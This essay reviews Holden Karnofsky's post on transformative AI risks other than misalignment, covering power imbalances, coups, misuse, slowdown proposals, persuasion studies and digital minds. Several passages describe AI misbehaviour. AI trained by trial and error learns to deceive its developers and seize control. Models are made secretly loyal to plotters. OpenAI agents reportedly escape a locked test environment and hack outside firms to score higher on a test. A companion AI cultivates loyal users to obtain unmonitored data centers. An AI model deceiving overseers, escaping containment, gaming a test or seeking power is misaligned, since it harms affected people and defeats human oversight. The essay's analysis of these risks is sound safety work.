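# Holden Karnofsky's overview of transformative AI problems other than misalignment

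## What the post says and how it selects problems

Holden Karnofsky published the essay *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* on his blog, Cold Takes, in January 2023. He asks which problems of very advanced AI could permanently change the long-run future, and which of those deserve work before they arrive. He lists six. The first, that AI systems might pursue their own goals and take control from humans, was the subject of his previous several posts, and he still puts it first. The other five were newer topics for him. He sums up the whole situation as "we're not ready for this" and warns readers that they will find the discussion very unsatisfying, because many of the angles have received almost no attention.

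### Origin and author

The essay is part of a longer argument. In his 2021 *“Most important century” series*, Karnofsky argued that this century may matter more than any other, because AI could speed up science and technology so much that a radically unfamiliar future would arrive far sooner than most people imagine. In a September 2021 post in the series, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he put the chance of such AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

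In late 2022 Karnofsky turned to the danger of AI with the wrong goals, publishing four posts on Cold Takes between November 29 and December 22. They covered why AI might "aim" to defeat humanity, why safety is hard to measure, what grounds there are for hope, and the problem of deploying AI during a race. The overview followed on January 5, 2023, the date that GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, gives for a cross-post. Eight days later he returned to misalignment with a post on how the world could stumble into catastrophe. His guide to the AI material on Cold Takes lists only the overview under "Other high-stakes risks of AI."

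Karnofsky came to AI from philanthropy. He co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He sat on the board of the AI company OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

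That headline points to a conflict of interest. Amodei is a co-founder of Anthropic, and each of the seven co-founders held stock worth about $20 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. In comments on an effective altruism forum, Karnofsky disclosed that Amodei had pledged to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, the interviewer Rob Wiblin raised the family's stake in Anthropic. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and advised listeners to think about the incentives of anyone who speaks from inside a company. Amodei had already co-founded Anthropic when Karnofsky wrote the overview, so the conflict existed then too. It bears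 most directly on his discussion of whether to help particular companies lead.

### The terms

Since 2016, Karnofsky has used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition specifies the AI's effects but not what kind of system would produce them. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it (*What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, 2019), and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is unclear what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution. This vagueness is less of a problem in the overview than it might be, because Karnofsky has a particular kind of system in mind, AI that can automate scientific and technological research.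 He calls it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement).

He expects so much from PASTA because of a feedback loop. For most of economic history, he argues, more resources supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. In a cartoon on Cold Takes, eight ideas each raise the food supply by half, so 8 units of food become 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, which feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth leveled off and extra resources made people richer without making more of them. AI could restart it, since extra resources would then pay for more AI systems that do research, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky writes that standard models of economic growth imply that a technology able to fully automate innovation would send productivity to infinity this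 century.

An infinite result suggests that a model is being applied outside its valid range, and the cartoon has the same problem. A second round at the same rate would multiply the food supply by 1.5²⁰⁵, roughly a 1 followed by 36 zeros, so at some point ideas must yield less or run into physical limits. Karnofsky's estimate of how far the loop runs before then is "perhaps" hundreds of years' worth of advances in a few months. Much of the overview depends on this premise of explosive progress. If research became only a few times faster, institutions would have more time to react and several of the problems would look less urgent.

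Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Karnofsky thinks it could arise by accident. Developers train AI by trial and error, rewarding the behavior they judge to be good. Where they are confused or misinformed, they will reward wrong answers and may teach the system to deceive them. A sufficiently capable system that has learned unintended aims might then take control of the world and kill or contain humans so that they can't interfere.

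Digital people are a hypothetical technology: computer simulations of specific persons, living in virtual environments and reacting to them as the originals would. Anyone with the hardware could copy them or run them faster than a human brain. Karnofsky has argued that they would probably be conscious and deserve human rights. (Digital minds is the wider term, taking in AI systems as well.)

Digital people are also his clearest illustration of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. No ruler or ideology has lasted forever, partly because people age and die, which digital people need not do. Whoever ran their virtual environment could even program it to reset the whole community to an earlier state whenever, say, a different party came to power. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, though he adds that the same stability could protect human rights permanently.

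In the September 2021 post, Karnofsky set out two priorities, which he called caution and competition. Caution means avoiding a rushed or reckless transition that ends badly for everyone. Competition puts the most weight on who develops transformative AI first, on the view that the leading governments and companies will make the key decisions. The two priorities often lead to opposite actions, since people focused on competition tend to want AI development to go as fast as possible, while those focused on caution see haste as one of the main dangers. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that he put serious weight on both.

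### The selection test

Karnofsky begins with a view he rejects, that AI mainly speeds up science and technology. On this view, people keep doing the same things as before, good and bad, only more and faster, and end up with the future they would have had anyway, so there is no need for special preparation. Advancing technology would bring strange events even without AI, and many risks are too hard to predict now and easier to deal with as they come up.

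He thinks the view is wrong but a good starting point, since it puts the burden on anyone who wants to add a problem to the list. To get on, a candidate has to meet three conditions, which Karnofsky runs together and which are easier to apply separately:

- AI must change what people should focus on, beyond bringing forward what was going to happen anyway.
- The stakes must be extreme: the future could look "durably and dramatically different" depending on how people handle the development of transformative AI.
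- Doing the right things ahead of time could make a big, lasting difference.

A dangerous invention does not qualify merely because it arrives in 2050 instead of 2150. The post also excludes severe shocks from which societies recover in a generation and disasters that nobody could do anything about in advance.

Explosive progress matters most to the third condition. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that for a lot of technologies, he would like people to go ahead and address problems as they appear. But that policy requires enough time to fix problems after they appear, and in his guide on Cold Takes he writes that he does not think society can count on adapting as it goes when AI drives the pace of change.

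The test is coarse. Karnofsky assigns no probabilities to the problems and does not say how large a difference must be to count. He also does not require that a problem be neglected, though he says most of these are. A problem passes if he can imagine it mattering in the way the test requires, and he guesses that his list is far from complete. Inclusion is therefore a reason to look at a problem, but not much evidence of how likely or solvable it is.

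Karnofsky asks in an appendix whether the future would be good if people handled the listed issues neither brilliantly nor disastrously, and got roughly the future they would have had without AI, only sooner. He finds grounds for optimism in two centuries of better health, less poverty and less violence for humans (he concedes that animals are another matter), and in the possibility that advanced technology makes good lives very cheap to provide. He also sees a risk that one person or a small group ends up ruling the world, and a risk that competition becomes so unrestrained that the winning organizations leave no room for leisure, love or art. He guesses that average quality of life is more likely to be better than today's than worse, but he is "very far from confident" in it. A reader who guessed the other way would have good reason to work on the problems that the first condition excludes.

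### The six headings

Six candidates make the list on Cold Takes.

1. Misaligned AI could displace humans as the species that determines how things play out, and the other five problems seem irrelevant if that happens.
2. Power imbalances could follow from a short lead in AI, so it matters which countries or coalitions are in front.
3. Early applications of AI, the uses people find for it before it speeds up science across the board, might set a lasting course.
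4. New life forms, meaning AI systems and digital people, would force early decisions about rights, voting and design that could be hard to undo.
5. Persistent policies and norms, such as a society's attitude to animals, may change more slowly than technology and survive explosive progress intact, which would make it worth improving them beforehand.
6. Speed of development is a problem if human society cannot adapt well to rapid, radical change, and in that case limiting the pace would help.

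The last of these fits the test a little awkwardly, because the first condition excludes mere acceleration, and acceleration is the complaint here. Karnofsky's point is that different parts of society would speed up by different amounts, so the result would no longer be the same future arriving sooner. In the body of the essay he heads the passage "Slow it down?", which is a better description, since the item is more a possible remedy for several of the other problems than a sixth problem.

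Misuse and persuasion, two familiar worries, have no headings of their own. Misuse, meaning individuals or small groups using AI to cause mass harm, comes up at the end of the discussion of power imbalances, where Karnofsky turns from AI controlled by too few people to AI that spreads too widely and too quickly. His example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. He mentions persuasion as an example of an early AI application that might cause widespread dysfunction before AI does much for science.

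### Technological unemployment as a test case

Karnofsky also raises technological unemployment as a candidate, then partly withdraws it. Technological unemployment is a large, sustained rise in joblessness caused by machines outcompeting people at too many jobs. It fits under persistent policies and norms because, if AI is going to cause it, governments might do well to set up new safety nets now, such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). This reasoning holds only if such programs are easier to establish now than later.

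Technological unemployment meets the first condition well enough, because past automation moved workers into other jobs and AI might leave no other jobs to move into. On the second condition, Karnofsky has "some doubts" about how big the issue will be. *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, from October 2021, gives his reasons. If AI replaced truck drivers, more than 3 million Americans would need new work, and he expects they would find it, as displaced workers have before. Unemployment was around 5 to 6 percent when he wrote, about the same as 50 years earlier. Those drivers would be out of work for good only if AI were better than them at essentially every task anyone would pay for. He lists caregiving, intricate physical work, producing training data for AI, and even small picturesque farms as possible remaining sources of work, perhaps at good wages if automation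 made everyone else richer.

Karnofsky thinks that AI able to do everything that, say, the least skilled tenth of humans can do would be extraordinarily versatile, and that PASTA would follow soon after. PASTA might even come first, since a system can automate research without manual dexterity or a bedside manner. People could therefore have "bigger things to worry about" by the time lasting unemployment arrived. This argument is only about the order of events, so mass unemployment could still come eventually.

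His second doubt concerns the third condition. He does not see why it would be easier to change policy today than once mass unemployment has arrived. He also worries, more generally, that it is very hard to design policies now that will reliably make things better in a radically changing world. The first point is in tension with his own case for early preparation, because if society cannot count on adapting as it goes, it is not obvious that it can count on passing a basic income in time. Mass unemployment would be visible, though, and millions of people without work would press for a remedy, whereas nobody presses for rules on digital people. But that pressure would help only if legislatures had enough time to act.

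People have continued to disagree about the size of the problem since then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky's brother-in-law, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. People who study labor markets mostly disagree with the people who build AI about this, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Amodei's forecast fits Karnofsky's view that office work may go before manual work, but it conflicts with his treatment of temporary displacement, which he passed over in 2021 as not importantly different from the ordinary churn of the economy. Unemployment could reach 20 percent without AI outperforming people at everything, if jobs disappeared faster than people could retrain.

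## Unequal power, wide access and the speed of development

### What a lead is worth

Karnofsky worries about power imbalances because he assumes explosive progress, which means that whoever gets transformative AI a few months early could end up with technology hundreds of years ahead of everyone else's. On Cold Takes, he compares this to how a few smallish European states took over much of the world.

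Suppose AI yields 200 years of progress in 4 months, or 50 years a month, and one country starts 3 months before its rival. After the leader's fourth month, it has 200 years of new technology, and the rival, which has had only one month, has 50. The 150-year lead lasts as long as both sides continue at the same rate.

That pace might not last. Karnofsky himself thinks that innovation in any field gets harder as people do more of it. If so, the leader would make its biggest gains early and the rival would then catch up. If the pace halved every month, with the same 200 years of progress in the first four, the gap would be about 93 years after four months and about 12 after seven. The calculation also assumes that nobody copies or steals anything. A rival that stole the AI itself a month after the leader got it would be one month behind, or 50 years. New designs also have to be built and tested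 before they can be used in a war. If the leader could put only ten years' worth of new technology into use before the rival caught up, its military lead would be ten years.

The biggest unknown is how fast AI will advance. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that once AI matches human AI researchers, there is about a 50 percent chance of at least several years' worth of AI progress in the next six to 12 months. If five years' progress happened in 12 months, a 3-month lead would equal 15 months of ordinary progress, which is an advantage but not obviously enough to conquer others. The outcome also depends on who starts with more resources and who is defending, though Karnofsky thinks a large enough technological edge can outweigh both.

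### Deals and favorites

Karnofsky suggests two ways to make a dangerous imbalance less likely or less harmful. One is for two equally matched parties to agree in advance to share their resources and territory, whoever develops transformative AI first, so that neither has to race for everything. They would have to agree while both still fear losing, because the winner would have little reason to share afterward. But a winner 150 years ahead could ignore the agreement. Karnofsky wrote that he did not know what such agreements would look like or whether anyone could enforce them, and had not seen much work on the question.

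By 2025 Karnofsky was less attached to equality. He told 80,000 Hours that the US might find it easier to get a deal not to race if it had a big lead, because when two countries are nearly level, the one that cheats could win. Agreements to share the winnings appeal to sides that don't know who will win, but an agreement to slow down may need a leader far enough ahead to do so safely. He also wondered whether countries could agree on the more modest goal of getting through the arrival of advanced AI without big changes in the balance of power.

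The other remedy is to help a particular country or company develop transformative AI first. Karnofsky thinks it matters enormously who leads, and that non-authoritarian countries would arguably be better than authoritarian ones, but he distrusts most attempts to act on this. People get more animated about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about avoiding a disaster that nobody intends. They also tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are, and to overrate people who resemble themselves. He has seen two companies each say that it must build transformative AI before the other does.

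Karnofsky is "quite nervous" about lobbying American officials to win the race to develop transformative AI. He expects them to focus on competing and neglect caution, perhaps through a national project that races ahead. Other governments might respond with their own projects, and some could mobilize public money faster than the US. The US might therefore be more likely to lead if most research stayed in private companies.

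In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky called maintaining an American lead a legitimate goal but rejected using that lead to crush other countries. Wiblin worried that a policy of total victory would make a preemptive war more likely. The arithmetic above supports Wiblin's concern, because a country that expects to fall 150 years behind within months has a strong reason to attack before that happens.

### A test for good decision-makers

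Choosing a good leader to back is difficult because people's behavior today is weak evidence of what they would do with enormous power. Karnofsky's tentative criterion on Cold Takes is willingness to hurt one's own chances of being in the lead to help everyone avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He compares it to the judgment of Solomon, in which the true mother gives up her claim to a baby rather than let the king cut it in half. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can return the lead to a company that slows down, the way Solomon returned the baby to its mother, so the people who pass the test may no longer have the power to make the key decisions.

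Anthropic's decision on February 24, 2026 to drop its commitment to pause is a hard case for the test, and an awkward one because Karnofsky led the work on it. Since 2023 the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had said that it would pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do, and lists more demanding ones, such as protection against theft by hostile states, as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strict safeguards, which it could loosen if competitors did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

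Read literally, the test counts against Anthropic, which withdrew a promise to give up its lead under certain conditions. Many critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that the company had benefited from the promise and should answer for breaking it. thezvi adds that if Anthropic treats cooperation as impossible, other companies will be less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

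Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that a company that pauses alone mostly makes room for others, since some firms not far behind the frontier would see the pause as an opportunity. He also doesn't expect a pause to alarm the world into action, because the evidence is likely to be ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping people produce biological and chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a pause on such evidence would look like crying wolf. He also says the old rule put enormous pressure on staff to find that a model was below the threshold, since the opposite finding could have forced the company to stop.

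Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the change but later came around to it. They note that an escape clause had always made the pause conditional and that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also say that a company that blames its position on a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation.

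An outsider applying Karnofsky's test cannot tell a company that is unwilling to make a sacrifice from one that believes the sacrifice would achieve nothing, because both keep going. He told 80,000 Hours that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, and that in less clear cases he would ask what a pause could accomplish. That is a sensible way to decide, but nobody outside the company can know the decision in advance, and the original test was appealing because outsiders could observe the sacrifice.

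### How a small group could seize power

Even if a country has a safe lead in AI, its citizens may not be safe. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky described two ways one person might use AI to take over, a danger he now ranks fairly close to misalignment.

In one scenario, a head of state turns the armed forces over to AI and robots faster than other countries do and uses the advantage against everyone else. The ruler might also stay in power indefinitely by using digital copies of himself to supervise the population. In the other, someone at an AI company, or a hacker who breaks into one, makes a model secretly loyal to them, and the economy and the military come to depend on it before anyone discovers this.

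Today anyone who wants to do something terrible on a large scale needs many helpers, each of whom has a conscience and might tell someone. Both plans get around this because AI could do all of the helpers' jobs. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, and conclude that a very small group could stage a coup even in an established democracy. Besides openly loyal AI workforces and secret loyalties, they discuss exclusive access, in which officials or company leaders keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, strategy and hacking while everyone else has weaker ones. They recommend that companies check their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than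 one supplier. No such coup has happened, so the argument can't be checked against a real case and is better evidence of what would make a coup easier than of how likely one is.

Karnofsky first suggests safeguards inside AI companies. A developer could keep a full record of how it trains each model and require a second person to approve the data and the purpose, with no exception for the chief executive. It could also train AI to refuse to help with a power grab. He is wary of going much further, because an AI that reported or sabotaged its users would sometimes act against innocent people. A minimal version is an AI that follows the law, although that would do less to restrain a head of state who can change the law. Karnofsky does not claim to have a plan that would bring the risk below 1 percent.

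Karnofsky has also shifted his emphasis in security from preventing the theft of models to preventing tampering. If three of ten similar companies make their models impossible to steal, a hostile state will steal from one of the other seven. But the world would have three suppliers it can rely on if those companies made their models impossible to tamper with.

### Access that spreads too widely

Exclusive access is less of a problem if everyone has the same AI, but then people who want to kill as many others as they can will have it too. Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) discusses this danger and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly through luck. In his best-known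 example, he imagines that nuclear weapons are easy to make from household materials. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to use them, but that would be enough to destroy cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably solve global coordination problems or stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and some people and groups have destructive motives. AI that sped up research would produce new technologies much faster, leaving less time to examine each one.

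Bostrom considers far more effective policing, including constant surveillance, and stronger global governance. These could prevent a lone attacker from releasing a disease, but a government that can watch everyone that closely can also find every dissident, so a remedy for the dangers of wide access could make concentrated power permanent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar conflict. Wiblin suggested that they make a power grab harder, since the plotters' opponents have the same technology. Karnofsky mostly agreed, though he noted that a head of state also has an army. But open weights also let an attacker remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

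AI companies face this conflict when they try to stop others from copying their models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations," which train one model on the outputs of another, and saying that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Less copying would slow the spread of dangerous abilities but also protect Anthropic's lead. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the best systems with several parties, which would partly resolve the conflict if there were enough parties to check one another and few enough to vet.

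How much diffusion matters depends on what an attacker could do with the AI. In 2025 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that cyberattacks worried him much less than biological weapons. Hackers have done little damage to critical infrastructure, where operators can usually restart a system by hand within hours. He found even Russia's attacks on Ukraine "pretty underwhelming." Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If that fails, they can take the annoying but possible steps of disconnecting systems or making people prove their identity more often. Biological weapons have not caused a catastrophe either, but natural pandemics have, and Karnofsky finds it harder to say how anyone would stop a deliberate one.

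A year later, AI hacking looked more serious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. No human attacker had asked them to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. The incident was much less severe than a disabled power grid, so it does not refute Karnofsky's claim that a single attack is unlikely to be catastrophic, but it makes it harder to treat hacking as a minor problem separate from the control of AI. Five months before the disclosure, Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy without giving a reason, as Williams and Freund noted.

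The evidence on biological risk is less clear. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it can run, but that this does not show how much they would help an attacker. An extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. Karnofsky's ranking is still defensible, but it depends on how bad a pandemic could be, because cyberattacks would rank first if judged by the harm done so far.

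### Slow it down?

Slower progress would reduce several of these dangers. If 200 years of progress took 4 years instead of 4 months, a 3-month lead would equal 12.5 years of progress, and governments would have longer to respond to a dangerous invention. In the 2023 post, Karnofsky wrote that slowing down is hard because each company and government wants to get ahead, or at least not fall far behind, but that agreements or regulations could help everyone move more slowly together.

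Two years later he rejected a common version of this idea, that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma where everyone would prefer to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He told 80,000 Hours that it explains "almost nothing" about the challenge of AI risk, because too many developers want to race. Some don't believe in the dangers, and some may accept some risk of destroying the world for a chance at the most successful business of all time. He expects that if everyone who shares his concerns left AI development, it would slow down only slightly. This argument justifies his own job at Anthropic, which is a reason to examine it carefully. It is also limited in scope, since he still thinks that getting the risk really low would take rules that everyone has to follow, including the companies that prefer to race.

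Several developments in 2026 fit the prisoner's dilemma better than Karnofsky allowed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. In June Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On July 28 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives were among the signers. OpenAI's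 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dario Amodei both signed. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the letter asks for mechanisms to prepare for a slowdown but does not ask for one now.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry has to slow its progress so that work on the risks can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karnofsky's critics would expect the three men's companies to slow down together if they could, and all three now say they want to. But praising a slowdown is easy until there is an agreement to sign, and Karnofsky's argument in February was mostly about firms slightly behind the leading ones.

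Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation. AI companies would have to assess their risks and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that, in the meantime, Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

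The delay comes closer to passing Karnofsky's test than the February policy did, though it is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. At 50 years of progress a month, a six-week delay would reduce a company's lead by about 70 years. At the present pace the company would lose far less, so one that accepts such a delay today might well refuse one during explosive progress.

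The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to the September essay, arguing that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the direction of the company that is winning. Amodei's plan for legislation partly answers Karpf, since it gives the government power over Anthropic too. It does less to answer an older accusation, which Amodei himself mentioned in September, that Anthropic shapes the rules to suit itself (regulatory capture). A rule that makes every company wait in turn would slow them all down but leave the leader in front. Government control has another drawback. Officials who can block any company's training can also decide whose goes ahead, and that power would be very useful to a head of state who wanted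 exclusive use of the strongest AI.

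## Early uses of AI, digital minds and lasting norms

A government that gained exclusive use of the strongest AI might keep it permanently. Three other problems on Karnofsky's list also start with early choices that outlast the conditions in which people made them: what people first use AI for, what rights and rules they set for digital minds, and what values a society holds when explosive progress begins. These choices matter much in the long run only if something makes them persist, and Karnofsky says little about what would.

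### Persuasion before science

AI may become good at some tasks well before others, and Karnofsky worries that persuasion will come before science. Writing on Cold Takes, he hopes people could, with effort, steer early AI toward education and truth-seeking, and away from manipulation or confirming users' existing beliefs. Manipulation could do lasting damage because a public that reasons badly would then make the later decisions about AI, including how to repair the damage.

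By July 2025 Karnofsky thought people overrated mass persuasion. He told 80,000 Hours that a million more scientists would greatly speed up a field, but a million more persuasion experts would achieve "not very much." Political campaigns already spend heavily on changing votes, and the methods that work are simple, like highlighting issues where voters already agree with the candidate. He thought studies reporting huge effects mostly asked people about things they had never considered and would not act on, and that changing a vote is much harder.

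Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 6,923 people chat by text with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

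AI seems to have won through volume, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. This partly supports Karnofsky, since AI found no brilliant message that debaters had missed. But no human can type as fast as AI, so the result also suggests that extra persuasive labor matters more than he thought.

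His distinction between opinions and behavior holds up better, though not completely. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and there was no significant correlation between the two effects. Most of the added signatures came from people who already supported the cause. So opinion surveys are a poor guide to behavior, as Karnofsky said, but AI can change behavior considerably when the act takes little effort and the person already agrees.

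Votes are harder to study. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI argue for candidates before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Americans who talked to an AI that favored Kamala Harris became about 2 points more likely to say they would vote for her. In Canada, people whose AI favored Mark Carney were about 8 points more likely to say they would choose him than people whose AI favored his opponent. Nobody observed the actual votes.

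How long the effects last matters most for Karnofsky's question. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later and found that AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They had also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the professional fundraisers raised it by 7, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation is therefore unlikely to do lasting damage to anyone's judgment.

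It is also hard to get people to talk to a political chatbot without paying them. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political said that 2.5 million messages had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If each conversation changed votes as much as the American experiment changed intentions, the firm would have gained its clients 400 to 600 votes. That could decide a very close race, but it falls far short of widespread dysfunction.

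AI could also do more lasting harm by filling public debate with false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, measuring only opinions. They estimated that about 30 percent of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16 percent on average. Participants in the 2026 experiment with debaters could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on the people who train and instruct the AI, which supports Karnofsky's view that developers' early choices matter.

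But those developers cannot decide for everyone. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. In a modest example of the steering Karnofsky had in mind, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the research, does not allow the release of most transcripts from the 2026 experiment, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive AI.

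The same product can also both educate and persuade. Wisconsin Public Radio reported on a virtual assistant that texted undecided voters before a state Supreme Court election and offered to answer their questions. The groups behind it said it would help people make an informed decision, but they also wanted it to help one candidate, Chris Taylor. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot meant only to inform people about a ballot and found no clear effect on how they voted. Developers can build tools that inform without persuading, but campaigns have more reason to pay for tools that persuade.

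### Companions

Karnofsky makes an exception for AI companions. He told 80,000 Hours that people are bad at changing a stranger's mind about something the stranger cares about, but friends and partners can get people to believe and do almost anything. If 1 or 10 percent of the population were completely loyal to an AI companion, an AI that wanted power would have human allies. He imagines a companion telling its user that the world is unfair to them both and that they have a right to data centers nobody monitors.

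He also worries about addiction, which he considers the most consistent way technology has made life worse. An AI companion that listens well and always flatters could be "junk food for relationships": it would satisfy the immediate desire for company but make a real partner or family less likely. Wiblin doubted that companions would be much more compelling than the games and social media people already overuse. Karnofsky replied that someone can have several addictions at once, and that each can take away a different good thing. He conceded that he did not know whether many people would want such companions.

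The persuasion experiments can't settle this because their participants talked to strangers, typically for 14 minutes or less. A single chat is fairly harmless because its effect fades, but a companion could repeat a message every day for years, so the effect might never fade. Attachments to companions would also be hard to undo by law. A government that waited ten years to ban companions would be taking away what millions of voters regarded as their closest friend, whereas a ban in the first year would annoy only a few hobbyists.

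### What people might owe digital minds

AI companions may also change how people think about AI rights. Karnofsky expects that once people have AI friends and coworkers, most will feel they should not treat AIs in ways the AIs object to. He thinks there is a very good chance that nobody will ever know more than we do now about whether AIs are "really conscious," and he isn't sure that it matters.

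*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed treatment of the subject that Karnofsky recommends. It lists claims that Bostrom and Shulman find plausible but don't confidently endorse. They start from the view that a computer running the right kind of computation could be conscious, whatever it is made of. They also propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon or began as a copy. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living brain would reject most of what follows about suffering. But the political problems would remain if a society gave AIs legal rights anyway.

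Consent shows why rules made for humans may not carry over to digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman say that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But a developer could design an AI that agrees to anything. Employers would also want unusually compliant digital people, so one such person could make enormous numbers of copies of itself and form an exploited underclass in which everyone had consented. So they add that nobody should make a mind that will probably suffer, even one that would be glad to exist.

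They do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, and some early choices about motivation are unavoidable, since every AI has to be trained somehow. But it is hard to decide which kinds of engineering of minds to forbid. Karnofsky described an unresolved disagreement about training an AI to say that it is having a good time. Some people think this would make it happy, while others think it would hide the evidence that it is not.

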